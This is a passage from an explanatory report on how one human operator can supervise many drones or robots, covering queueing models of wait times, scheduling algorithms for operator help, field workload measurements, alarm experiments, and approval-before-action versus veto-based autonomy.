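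mean wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where S is the average time for an answer and ρ is the utilization.

The third column of the table comes from this formula. The last two columns come from a related model in which a waiting drone makes no further requests until it has its answer, then works for another 20 minutes on average.

| Drones | Load on the operator if every drone keeps asking | Mean wait if every drone keeps asking (minutes) | Mean wait if waiting drones stop asking (minutes) | Drones at work on average if waiting drones stop asking |
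|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 19 |
| 30 | 75% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| 36 | 90% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33 |
| 38 | 95% | 9.5 | 1.8 | 34 |
| 40 | 100% | no stable value | 2.1 | 35 |
| 60 | 150% | no stable value | 9.5 | 40 |
| 80 | 200% | no stable value | 19.5 | 40 |

Going from 36 drones to 38 adds only 5 percentage points to the load but more than doubles the wait, because it halves the operator's spare time from 10 percent to 5. The operator needs this time to clear the backlog that forms when several requests arrive close together. With 40 drones there is no spare time, so the queue tends to keep growing for as long as the mission lasts.

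These are long-run averages. With 38 drones and a queue that starts empty, the average wait takes many hours to settle at 9.5 minutes, so it would be shorter during a one-hour mission.

If waiting drones stop asking, the queue can never grow longer than the size of the team. This model fits drones that need rescue, because one with a frozen camera won't find any trucks to ask about. The waits are much shorter, but only because so many drones are idle. The operator answers at most two requests a minute, and each answer lets a drone work for 20 minutes, so he can never keep more than 40 drones working. In a team of 80, the other 40 are waiting, and beyond about 50 drones, almost every drone added only makes the queue longer. A drone that keeps searching while it waits for permission to strike is closer to the first model, because it may find a second truck before the operator has looked at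 the first.

The same calculation shows how much the simulated team of 80 munitions depended on making most decisions itself. Its scripted commanders took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes to reply, an average of 62.5 seconds if every time in that range was equally likely. The calculation assumes that a run lasted half an hour, that the whole reply time was work, and that reply times ran on the same clock as the mission. Two commanders would then have had 60 minutes between them. Answering all of the roughly 100 decisions in a run would have taken about 104 minutes, so they would have fallen far behind. The agents actually passed on about 20 decisions, or 21 minutes of work, which is 35 percent of the time available. A team three times as large that asked at the same rate would have had more requests than two commanders could answer.

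Drones that may decide for themselves can leave the queue when it gets too long. In the earlier example at the bridge, it was worth waiting for the operator if he took less than 2 minutes and 40 seconds on average. If all the drones had requests like that one, the average wait, including the 30 seconds he takes to answer, would be 2.5 minutes with 32 drones and almost 2.9 minutes with 33. With 33 drones, any of them would therefore do better to act alone. If they all did, the queue would empty and asking would be worthwhile again, so the team could swing back and forth between sending the operator too many requests and sending him none.

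### Long and short requests

The wait depends on how much answers vary in length, as well as on their average length. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait with 36 drones would be 2.25 minutes, half the value in the table. If instead nine requests in ten took 10 seconds to answer and the tenth, from a drone with a serious problem, took three and a half minutes, the average would still be 30 seconds and the utilization still 90 percent. But the mean wait would rise to 11.25 minutes, because many short requests would have to wait behind a long one.

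The simplest remedy is to take the short requests first. In this example, the mean wait then falls from 11.25 minutes to just under 3. The short requests wait about a minute and a half, while the long ones wait over 15 minutes, which may be too long if the waiting drone is running out of fuel. The routing rule also requires knowing in advance which requests will be short.

Two operators with 36 drones each could also share a single queue of 72. This would reduce the mean wait from 4.5 minutes to 2.1, because neither operator would sit idle while the other had requests waiting, assuming that each can help any drone equally well. But in the 2009 study, pairs of operators who shared 24 search-and-rescue robots found no more victims than pairs who divided the robots between them.

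### What the simple queue leaves out

A clerk can turn from one customer to the next almost at once, but an operator first has to choose a drone and work out what is happening around it. Crandall and colleagues call the time this takes the switching time. If it adds 15 seconds to each 30-second answer, 20 drones take up 75 percent of the operator's time instead of 50, and the mean wait rises from 30 seconds to 2 minutes and 15 seconds. The queue then grows without limit at 27 drones rather than 40.

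Switching time is hard to measure because an operator who isn't helping any vehicle may be choosing the next one or may just be watching the team. Crandall and colleagues didn't try to separate the two, since that would require knowing the operator's intentions. They also thought that neglect time and interaction time were too crude to predict much of what happens in a team, so they built a model from records of real sessions. The records show the state of each vehicle and which one the operator was helping at every moment. The model samples from these records how vehicles change with and without help, how long the operator takes to switch, and which vehicle the operator picks. It then simulates a new mission by drawing a switching time and a vehicle, simulating the help and its effects, and repeating these steps.

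In a study with simulated search-and-rescue vehicles, the model described the observed teams accurately and could predict the effect of changes to the interface or to the vehicles' autonomy. Like the simple queue, it assumes that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time and that each vehicle has its own independent task.

Requests can also take longer to handle after they have waited. In *Optimal Real-time Scheduling of Human Attention*, Yao and Zhang model a robot whose performance falls toward a minimum while it works alone and rises more slowly toward a maximum while a person helps. Suppose performance runs from 0 to 1, and a drone loses 20 percent of its current value each minute alone but makes up 10 percent of the gap to the maximum each minute with help. A drone that starts at 0.8 and waits 5 minutes falls to 0.26. It then needs about 12 minutes of help to get back to 0.8, while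 the performance of the drones behind it in the queue keeps falling.

Yao and Zhang prove that, in their model, any delay lowers a robot's total performance, so an operator with only one request should start it immediately. When several robots send requests at once, their method searches for the order that loses the least performance overall. The method doesn't let a new request interrupt the one in progress. Interrupting might sometimes be better for the robots, but it would force the operator to keep switching between requests.

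The operator's speed and accuracy may also change under load. With 36 drones, he must average no more than 33 seconds per request to keep the queue stable. If a long queue flusters him and he slows from 30 seconds to 34, he can no longer keep up, and the queue gets longer. If he hurries instead, and one answer in ten is so poor that the drone has to ask again, the 36 drones send 2 requests a minute instead of 1.8. At 30 seconds each, these take up all of his time.

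Finally, drones in a team often need help at the same time. If the radio network fails briefly and 40 drones request help when it returns, the last one waits 19.5 minutes, even if the operator has no other work that day. Averaging utilization over the whole mission hides such peaks.

### Choosing which drone to help next

The queue formulas assume that the operator helps only drones that have requested help. He might also help a drone before it gets stuck, for example by steering it through a crowded street. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that covers both kinds of help. In its model, each robot has a series of tasks, such as the waypoints of a delivery route. At each step, the robot may complete its task, make no progress or get stuck, and a stuck robot stays stuck until an operator frees it. Help changes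 the probabilities of these outcomes. Each robot loses points at every step until it reaches its goal.

A computer could in principle work out the best choice for every combination of states, but each added robot multiplies the number of combinations. Ten robots with 15 possible states each have over 500 billion combinations. The method avoids this calculation by treating the problem as a "restless bandit". In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler has to choose which of several machines to play. The bandit is restless if the machines change even when nobody plays them, as drones do when nobody helps them.

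Suppose operators charged drones a fee, in points, for each minute of help. A drone's Whittle index is the fee at which accepting help and going without it would be equally good. If a minute of help saves 8 points for a stuck drone and 3 for a drone in a crowded street, counting everything that follows, their indices are 8 and 3. At each step, the operators help the drones with the highest indices, provided those are above zero. The computer can calculate each drone's index separately and in advance, so during the mission it only has to compare one number per drone. If a drone joins or leaves the team, the other indices stay the same.

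The method requires that raising the fee for help never makes help the better choice for a drone that was better off without it at the lower fee. This requirement can fail because the higher fee also applies to later rescues, so getting help now may be better than risking getting stuck. Dahiya and colleagues derived a quick test, and any drone that passes it is guaranteed to meet the requirement. In 1,000 random cases with a strong weight on the future, 940 met the requirement, but the test confirmed only 452 of them. A designer whose drones fail the test may therefore still be able to use the method, but has to check the requirement numerically.

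In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the method lost at most about 13 percent more points than the best possible policy. The gap widened as the number of robots per operator rose, and nobody could compute the best policy for larger teams to see whether it kept widening. With up to 25 robots, Dahiya and colleagues compared the index with simpler rules:

- A reactive rule helped any stuck robot and chose at random if there were several. It did worst.
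- A short-sighted rule looked one or two steps ahead. It did better, but looking two steps ahead took about a minute per decision with nine robots and three operators, compared with about two millionths of a second for the index.
- Another rule helped whichever robot would lose the most by going without help at that step, as if an operator would be free to help it at every later step. It came closest to the index, which did best.

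These tests assumed that every robot's chances of success were known to the computer, that all operators were equally good, and that operators could switch between robots instantly. But a person following the index might have to switch drones at every step. The tests also treated the robots as independent, so the method wouldn't account for an idle drone that could fill an empty role in another plan.

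If the team knows its tasks and how long they take, it can plan the operator's whole mission in advance. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, consider robots that can do every task alone but do some faster with an operator's help. The aim is for the last robot to finish as early as possible. They prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known method can find it quickly for every large case.

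Their faster method starts with the robot that will finish last and adds help where it saves that robot the most time. When this no longer works, it looks for gaps in the operator's schedule. Suppose drones A and B each have two tasks:

| Task | Time alone (minutes) | Time with help (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A's first task | 10 | 6 |
| A's second task | 20 | 6 |
| B's first task | 14 | 14 |
| B's second task | 18 | 8 |

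Without help, A finishes after 30 minutes and B after 32. The method first adds help for B's second task, then for A's. The operator helps A from minute 10 to minute 16, and B has to wait for him until then, so B finishes at minute 24. Adding help for B's first task would not save any time. But the operator is idle for the first 10 minutes, so the method also has him help A with its first task, even though A was already going to finish early. A is then ready for its second task at minute 6, the operator is free before B needs him, and B finishes at minute 22.

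In random tests with two to four robots, this method came within 5 percent of the best schedule in over 90 percent of cases, while missions without any help took on average about 21 percent longer than the best schedule. In small and moderate cases, the method beat a rule that always helped the latest robot with its next task by 6 to 10 percent, but the difference shrank as the number of robots rose. In these tests, help never saved more time than the operator spent on it. With 40 robots and missions of equal length, one operator could therefore shorten the mission by at most about 2.5 percent, even with the best schedule.

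Cai and colleagues also assumed that every task takes exactly as long as expected. In his 2023 thesis, *Online Scheduling of Operator Assistance for Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai dropped this assumption and let the computer revise the schedule during the mission. Revising it only when new observations seemed to matter worked almost as well as revising it after every task, and took much less computing. But neither this method nor the index can give an operator more time, so for a large team it probably helps more to reduce the number of requests than to order them better.

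### Measured workload with a hundred robots

Field trials of large swarms took this approach. In OFFSET, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, teams of engineers sent swarms of small ground robots and drones into mock towns to find and secure targets. In November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's two commanders (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The commanders normally took turns, and each wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town and vehicles.

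The commander mostly dealt with groups of vehicles. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and he started its phases one by one. He could also issue a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. If a vehicle's path was blocked, it tried to find a way out itself, and the commander stepped in only if that took too long. Adams compares him, in an Oregon State University announcement, to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

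Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these data to estimate his workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 percent, were in the overload range. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2 percent, which is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.) On the busiest day, visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible in the air and on the roads. In the first 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74 different vehicles, and 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload.

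This is consistent with the queue, in which 40 drones were too many for one person because each was assumed to need 30 seconds of attention every 20 minutes. For 100 drones to take up only half of an operator's time, each could need that attention only once every 100 minutes. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so most flights would have to end without a request. Group commands make this possible. If 80 drones fly in eight groups, and each group needs 30 seconds every 20 minutes, they take up 20 percent of the operator's time instead of the 200 percent they would need individually, and the mean wait is under 8 seconds.

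One commander in the trials said he felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to deal with them individually. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the software assigned both kinds to the same tactics. He then had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people on the ground.

The number of vehicles did not predict overload well. The longest spell of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came when the radio network kept failing and the team had restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander was running over 100 simulated vehicles, and his workload stayed mostly in the normal range. This fits the idea that workload depends on how many problems reach the operator, though simulated vehicles couldn't block one another, which made them easier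 to manage than real ones.

Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload, not how long vehicles waited for him, so the measurements don't test the queue directly. The workload estimates are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the software used an average value for visual workload, probably the most important part of the job. The software was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft, and it apparently counted stress as physical effort at times. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the job harder.

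The commander also had help from people who watched for safety, changed batteries and kept the network running, and the researcher beside him relayed their messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided its work into five roles. One person turned the mission plan into tactics for the swarm, while another monitored the network and the health of the vehicles, so someone other than the operator could deal with a faulty drone.

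## Experiments on who chooses the next robot to help

A schedule for the operator's time is useful only if he can follow it without getting slower or making more mistakes. An operator who has just worked out where one robot is and what it can see may lose time if a computer then switches him to another.

An operator can find out which robot needs help in three ways. Without alarms, he watches the map and the camera pictures and decides for himself when to switch to another robot. If the robots can detect their own failures, they can prompt the switch by raising an alarm. The system can then list all the alarms and let him choose, or show one alarm and hold back the rest until he has dealt with it.

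A single alarm saves the operator from choosing which robot to help next and lets the designer set the order. It assumes that a system can direct a person's attention to a particular robot without making that person less efficient. Lewis, Chien and colleagues call this the attention scheduling hypothesis in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Their groups at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested it in two experiments with simulated ground robots that searched an office building for victims.

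The robots followed fixed routes, each with the same number of victims and failures. When a robot failed, the operator had to steer it by hand to its next waypoint, where it resumed driving itself. The operator's main task was to spot victims in the camera pictures and mark them on a map. To mark a victim, the operator had to select the robot, find it on the map, work out which way its camera was pointing, and estimate where the victim lay.

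### Six robots with equally hard failures

In Experiment I, 30 people who had never controlled robots supervised six of them for 15 minutes under each arrangement. A system crash destroyed a 31st person's data. The single alarm always showed the oldest failure. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. If two robots each need a minute of help, one of them has to wait a minute, whichever is helped first. Under the hypothesis, the single alarm should have worked as well as the full list.

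In the table, a "significant" difference is one that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the arrangements were equal.

| Average | No alarms | Full list | Single alarm, oldest first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time before the operator selected a failed robot (seconds) | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 | Full list shorter than no alarms |
| Total time before he selected a robot with a victim in view (seconds) | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 | Full list shorter than both others |
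| Total time robots spent without his attention (seconds) | 1,629 | 1,741 | 1,887 | Single alarm longer than no alarms |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking its victim (seconds) | 14.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 | Full list longer than no alarms |

A session lasted only 900 seconds, so the totals must combine the times of several robots. The six robots had a combined 5,400 seconds, and they spent about 22 percent of that waiting for the operator to notice a failure when there were no alarms, 21 percent with the single alarm and 17 percent with the full list.

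Operators with the full list also turned sooner to robots that had a victim in view, although the alarms didn't report victims. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) had already reported both improvements. Operators with the full list probably improved because they no longer had to search the screen for failures. Those with a single alarm may have kept searching, since they knew there could be other failures besides the one shown.

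However, no arrangement led to more victims found, a larger area searched or a lower workload. The evidence that the single alarm was worse than the full list comes mainly from one measure, the delay before operators turned to a robot with a victim in view. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, and among so many measures, one such result could easily be a coincidence.

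The last row of the table is also in doubt. Lewis and colleagues give these times in their text and state that operators with the full list took longest to mark a victim, but their summary table shows the full list as faster than no alarms. Their summary table is probably wrong, because the text gives the actual times and comments on the reversal. If so, the first experiment does not support their general conclusion that a full list helps operators mark victims faster, and that conclusion depends on the second experiment alone.

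### Eight robots with short and long failures

Experiment II was designed so that the schedule could do better than the operator. It used the four kinds of failure in Sycara's list, from a stuck robot to a position that no longer updates on the map. A pretest with ten people showed roughly how long each kind took to fix. The system could then show the shortest job first, which lets an operator fix the most failures in a given time.

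Thirty people, again without experience, supervised eight robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had the full list, and the other two had a single alarm that showed the shortest job in one and the oldest in the other. Under the hypothesis, shortest-first should have come out best, the full list second (as long as operators chose better than chance), and oldest-first last.

| Average per session | Full list | Single alarm, shortest first | Single alarm, oldest first | Significant differences |
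|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 | Full list more than oldest-first |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 | All three differ |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 | Oldest-first more than both others |
| Time from selecting robots to marking victims (seconds) | 389 | 478 | 583 | Full list shorter than oldest-first |
| Distance traveled by the robots (meters) | 321 | 310 | 293 | None |

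The number of victims found and the overall workload did not differ here either, although operators reported more frustration with the full list than with either single alarm. Two other differences were close to significant. Operators resolved more failures with shortest-first than with oldest-first (p = 0.057), and marking was faster with the full list than with shortest-first (p = 0.061). The paper's summary table lists both as effects.

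Operators who chose from the full list fixed as many failures as those who were shown a single alarm in shortest-first order, the best schedule in theory. Sycara reports that the operators with the full list did not follow shortest-first. Their equal performance with a worse order suggests that either the single alarm slowed people down or free choice had some other advantage.

Operators found about the same number of victims in each session but missed four more with the full list than with oldest-first. About four more victims must therefore have passed in front of the cameras with the full list, probably because the robots spent less time standing still. This could explain the extra misses even if the operators were just as attentive. Lewis and colleagues think the operators were less attentive because choosing which robot to repair left them less time for the camera pictures. Both explanations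 may be partly right.

In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded from this experiment that a system can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because shortest-first did not differ significantly from the best arrangement on any measure except missed victims, where it came second. But two years later, the group wrote that the two experiments together failed to confirm the hypothesis. The first conclusion is fair if the question is whether a schedule does any harm, but shortest-first did not improve on the operator's own choices, which is the purpose of a schedule.

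### Why a person's own choice might work better

One possible reason is the effort of switching between tasks. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) cites psychology experiments in which people who alternate between tasks are slower and make more errors than people who repeat one task. Part of the old task stays active in the mind and interferes with the new one. An operator who chooses when to switch can finish marking a victim first, or go to a robot whose problem resembles the one he has just solved. With a single alarm, he can't look ahead in this way.

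The shortest-first order may have reduced this effort by accident. It sorted failures by length, so similar ones tended to appear in a row and the operator could repeat the same steps, whereas oldest-first mixed them up. This would help explain why operators made more false marks with oldest-first than with shortest-first, although both showed only one alarm.

Lewis and colleagues also considered distance as a possible reason. An operator whom the system sends from a robot in one corner of the building to a robot in another has to learn his surroundings again, while an operator who chooses for himself might pick a robot nearby. If this were the reason, a scheduler could take distance into account. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues therefore went back to the records and measured how far apart the robots were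 each time an operator switched.

In the first experiment, operators who could choose from the full list did not stay closer. Their average distance was 23.1 units, compared with 22.7 for operators with the single alarm and 21.4 for those without alarms. In the second experiment, the averages were 42.6 for the full list, 43.0 for shortest-first and 45.4 for oldest-first, and none of the differences was significant. Lewis and colleagues abandoned distance as the explanation and left the cause as an open problem.

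Their measure was rough, though. It included every switch, because the records did not show whether an operator had switched to a robot to repair it or to look for victims. It also used straight-line distance, and in a building full of small rooms, two robots on either side of a wall can be close together but share no landmarks. The result rules out a simple preference for nearby robots, but not the possibility that operators chose robots whose surroundings they already knew.

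No experiment has directly tested the task-switching account. A single alarm takes away both the operator's choice and his overview of the team, and either loss could have caused the trouble. To separate the two, researchers could show one group the full list but make it help the robots in a fixed order. If that group did as well as people who chose freely, the loss of the overview would explain the trouble.

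### Recommending a robot instead of imposing one

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) found that letting operators choose freely has weaknesses too. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, 16 people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. Operators scored one point for each object fetched and lost one for each robot still in the maze after eight minutes. On-screen messages identified robots that had no task, needed help picking up an object, or were in danger of being left behind, and the operator chose which to help.

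Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, the operators could have left two outside and scored as well as with six, but only three people held any back. On average, operators sent more than six robots into the maze in the first minute. They spent much of the last minute ordering robots back out carrying nothing, often too late. The messages showed operators which robots needed help, but not that they had more robots inside than they could look after.

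Crandall and colleagues took their earlier model of operators and robots and replaced the part that described which robot the operator picked. They tried other rules in its place to see which would score best. Each rule was a set of eight priority lists, one for each minute of the mission. For example, an early list might give priority to robots without a task, and a late one to robots in danger of being left behind.

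The calculation is valid only if a new rule changes the order of help but not how long the operator takes to switch or how well he helps. This condition is very close to the attention scheduling hypothesis. After a second user study, Crandall and colleagues concluded that computing the best order and imposing it is not enough. Small changes in the situation can make such a model badly wrong, so they recommend using it to guide the operator while leaving him free to use his own judgment.

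### When robots don't report their failures

In both Pittsburgh experiments with alarms, the robots reported every failure, but real robots will miss some. Chien and colleagues (2018) had 48 students each supervise six robots for 15 minutes. Half had the full list and half had a single alarm with the shortest job first. Within each half, the system reported 90 percent of failures to some students and 50 percent to the others. The students knew the system wasn't perfect. It never raised a false alarm, so the experiment shows how people cope with missing alarms but not with false ones.

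With the more reliable system, students fixed more failures, and more victims came into view because the robots kept moving. But the students marked a smaller share of those victims, apparently because they spent more of their time on repairs and less on the camera pictures. When half the failures went unreported, students had fewer alarms to answer and had to check the cameras for robots that had failed without an alarm, which gave them more chances to notice victims.

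Workload was highest with a reliable full list and lowest with a reliable single alarm. A long list of genuine problems may be tiring, even for someone who can fix only one at a time. Chien, Lewis and colleagues had earlier published part of the results in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012). In that report, the two arrangements performed equally well, and better reliability raised both the repair success rate and the workload.

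The 2018 paper concludes that the shortest-first alarm gives stable performance however reliable the system is, and Yao and Zhang cite a comparison of the two arrangements to support much the same claim. The evidence is weak. The share of victims marked did not differ significantly with reliability under the single alarm, but the difference under the full list also narrowly missed significance. Each combination had only about 12 students, too few to show that an effect is absent.

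The stability may also have a less flattering explanation. Chien and colleagues analyzed the students' clicks with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each click depends on an underlying state that can't be observed. A program uses the order of the clicks to estimate which types of click each state tends to produce and how often one state follows another. There were six types of click: selecting a robot from the alarm panel, from its camera picture or from the map, steering it by hand, returning it to automatic control, and adding or deleting a victim mark.

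The program found that students with the full list and a reliable system followed a regular cycle. They picked a robot from the alarm panel, steered it to its waypoint, returned it to automatic control and went back to the panel. When the system was unreliable, they often went to the cameras instead. For example, they moved to the camera state 30 percent of the time after returning a robot to automatic control.

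With the single alarm, no state consisted mainly of clicks on the panel, whether or not the system was reliable. Students mostly selected robots from the camera pictures, and one state consisted mainly of marking victims. The arrangement limited which alarm they could see, but they could still select any robot through its camera. If they made little use of the panel, that may explain why missing alarms hardly affected them, and it would mean that this experiment, and perhaps the earlier ones, tested a schedule that people could partly ignore.

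Chien and colleagues call the states cognitive and take them as evidence of what operators intended. The clicks alone are not enough to show intent, because the record is the same whether a student clicked on a camera picture after seeing a victim or a frozen image.

### Two operators and 24 robots

With more robots, operators without alarms can lose track of some. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien gave 30 pairs of novices joint control of 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Half the pairs had to set waypoints for their robots, while the other half had robots that planned their own routes and needed help only when they got stuck. In the waypoint group, an average of about four of the 24 robots never received any instructions, and others stood idle after completing their first set.

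The pairs with self-navigating robots found about 16 victims on average, compared with about 12 for the other pairs. They found no more victims per square meter, so the gain came from searching a larger area. They also let victims pass out of view unmarked more often (about 70 times, compared with 43) and took longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot (31 seconds, compared with 19). An operator who has planned a robot's route already has some idea of where it is. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, suggest that automatic route planning may weaken an operator's situational awareness, even though it improves the overall result.

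The pairs could organize themselves as they liked. In 11 pairs both people looked after all the robots, in 12 they divided the robots between them, and seven followed no clear pattern. Pairs who shared all the robots found more victims and marked their locations more accurately than pairs who divided them, perhaps because a second person sometimes noticed what the first had missed. But eight of the 11 sharing pairs had self-navigating robots, compared with three of the 12 who divided them, so much of the sharing pairs' lead may have come from the robots. An analysis that allowed for this still found that organization affected the number of victims found per area searched, though the result was only just significant. Because the pairs chose how to work, the better pairs may also have been the ones who chose to share.

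Another approach to large teams queues pictures instead of robots. *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, by Brooks, Scerri and colleagues, describes an "image queue" that selects a few pictures that together cover much of the area. According to Sycara, the program first shows the picture that covers the most ground, then the one that adds the most new ground, and so on. Ten pictures covered 70 percent of what six robots had filmed in 15 minutes, and 100 covered 99 percent. Operators using the queue made fewer false marks and missed fewer victims than those using live video.

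This form of direction avoids some of the trouble with alarms. A picture of a room stays the same until the operator gets to it, and the operator can study it without taking over a robot. The method suits a search for people who can't move, like the victims in these simulations, but a picture of a moving truck might be useless after five minutes.

### What draws an operator's eye

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) looks more closely at switches that operators initiate. It presents a tool that records where a person looks while watching several robots, then replays some of the moments when their gaze moved. The person explains why they left one picture and why they went to the next. A language model groups these explanations into patterns, such as leaving a robot once it has put an object down, and the person corrects the patterns. The tool is meant to let designers adapt a robot's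 behavior to the habits of whoever supervises it.

Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots, with three camera views per robot. Zhou and colleagues scored each type of activity by dividing its share of the gaze shifts toward a robot by its share of the time. For example, grasping would score 1.5 if it took up 10 percent of a robot's time but drew 15 percent of the shifts. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and looking again when it seemed to have found something new.

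This works against an operator without alarms, because a stuck robot is the one that needs help. It may explain why the operators in Experiment I were slow to notice failures without alarms. But the people in the *Attune* study could not help the robots and had no failures to look for, so they had little reason to watch an idle robot. They also had to talk aloud as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

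The explanations are uncertain too. One participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues did not test alarms, but they suggest combining them with replay, because an alarm can bring an operator to a camera picture without keeping their attention there.

### From rescue robots to drone crews

All the Pittsburgh operators were novices with 15 to 30 minutes of training. A trained drone crew would probably choose better from a full list, because its members would recognize urgent problems faster. They might also follow a schedule better, because they would need less time to understand each new situation. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

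The failures were also simpler than many requests from drones. Each was a request for rescue that required the operator to steer the robot to its next waypoint, so he could be slow but could hardly make a wrong decision. Requests for judgment or authority take more thought, and switching away from them could take more effort. An operator comparing two pictures of a truck, for example, may have to start again if an alarm interrupts him.

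Shortest-first is a poor rule for aircraft because they use up fuel or battery while they wait. Suppose five drones have frozen cameras that take 30 seconds each to fix, and a sixth, with two minutes of battery left, needs a one-minute decision on where to land. Shortest-first would leave the sixth drone until last, and it would crash before the operator reached it. A novice with a full list that showed battery levels would probably help it in time.

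On the other hand, a full list of eight robots is easy to read. With 80 drones, there might be 40 alarms at once, and choosing among them would take time the operator needs for the drones. Lewis and colleagues expect schedules to become more useful as the choice gets harder, which is reasonable, but they tested at most eight robots with alarms. There is a little evidence from simulated drones. Chien and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which a display of upcoming bottlenecks in an operator's schedule helped only when it also offered solutions.

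It therefore seems sensible to recommend one request to a drone crew but keep the others visible. This fits the conclusion of Crandall and colleagues, although the Pittsburgh experiments never tried a full list with a recommendation. Seeing all the requests would also help an operator notice what they have in common. If 40 drones lose their video within a few seconds of each other, the likely cause is a failed radio relay, but an operator who saw only one alarm at a time might try to fix several cameras before realizing this.

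## Approval before action or action unless vetoed

Some requests will go unanswered however well the crew prioritizes them, so the software must treat a lack of reply as either a no or a yes. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it notifies the operator of its planned action and proceeds unless a person objects in time.

The two rules are adjacent levels on a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, in a report on undersea robots. The scale describes how much of a decision the machine takes over.

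| Level | What the machine does | What happens if the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Nothing |
| 5 (consent) | Proposes an action and carries it out if the operator approves | Nothing |
| 6 (exception) | Proposes an action and gives the operator a limited time to veto it | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The machine has already acted |
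| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if he asks or if its program calls for it | The machine has already acted |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | The machine has already acted |

At levels 5 and 6, the operator can see the same proposal and give the same answers. The levels differ only when he doesn't answer, in which case the system carries out the proposal at level 6 but not at level 5.

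### A 20-second window

Suppose a drone is watching a bridge when it sees a truck that its software identifies as the one the team is looking for. The truck will disappear into a forest in 20 seconds, so the drone proposes to follow it. The operator is busy with other drones and has a 60 percent chance of answering in time. The software is right about the truck in nine cases out of ten. The team loses 10 points if the right truck gets away, and 30 if the drone follows a wrong one, because that leaves the bridge unwatched. Assume for now that the operator's answers are always correct and that a delay of up to 20 seconds does no harm.

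Out of 100 such proposals, the operator answers 60, and both rules give the same result for those. Of the other 40, 36 concern the right truck and 4 the wrong one. Under consent, the drone stays at the bridge, and the team loses 36 × 10 = 360 points. Under exception, it follows the truck, and the team loses 4 × 30 = 120 points.

If q is the probability that the proposal is right, L_w the loss from a wrong action and L_m the loss from a missed one, exception does better when

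(1 − q) × L_w < q × L_m.

If a wrong action loses 30 points and a missed one loses 10, this is true as long as the software is right more than 75 percent of the time. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, consent does better only when a wrong action loses more than 90 points, or nine times as much as a missed one.

This condition doesn't depend on the share of proposals the operator answers. If he answered 90 percent instead of 60, the team would lose 90 points under consent and 30 under exception, so exception would still be better, but the choice would matter less.

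This is only true if right and wrong proposals are equally likely to go unanswered. Operators probably take longer to check a doubtful picture, so wrong proposals may go unanswered more often. If 8 of the 10 wrong proposals were among the 40 unanswered ones, consent would do better once a wrong action lost more than 40 points, instead of 90.

### Time and information to object

The operator may also answer in time but fail to notice that a truck is the wrong one. Suppose he recognizes only half of the wrong trucks he looks at. Of the 10 wrong proposals, he looks at 6 in time and stops 3. Under exception, the drone follows the other 7, even though he had the right to veto every one. Under consent, it follows only the 3 he approved by mistake. His mistakes add the same 3 wrong trucks under both rules, so they don't affect which rule is better.

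He will stop even fewer if he has many drones. In the earlier queue, where answers take 30 seconds on average, he would finish only 28 percent of them within 20 seconds of the request if he had 20 drones, and 6 percent if he had 36. At 6 percent, management by exception would be almost the same as full autonomy, and management by consent would be almost the same as forbidding the action.

The operator also needs enough information to decide whether to veto. If the message shows only the words "target truck" and a confidence of 92 percent, he has no basis for objecting, however long the veto window. A system that records whether he opened the message can at least distinguish a proposal he looked at and let pass from one he never saw.

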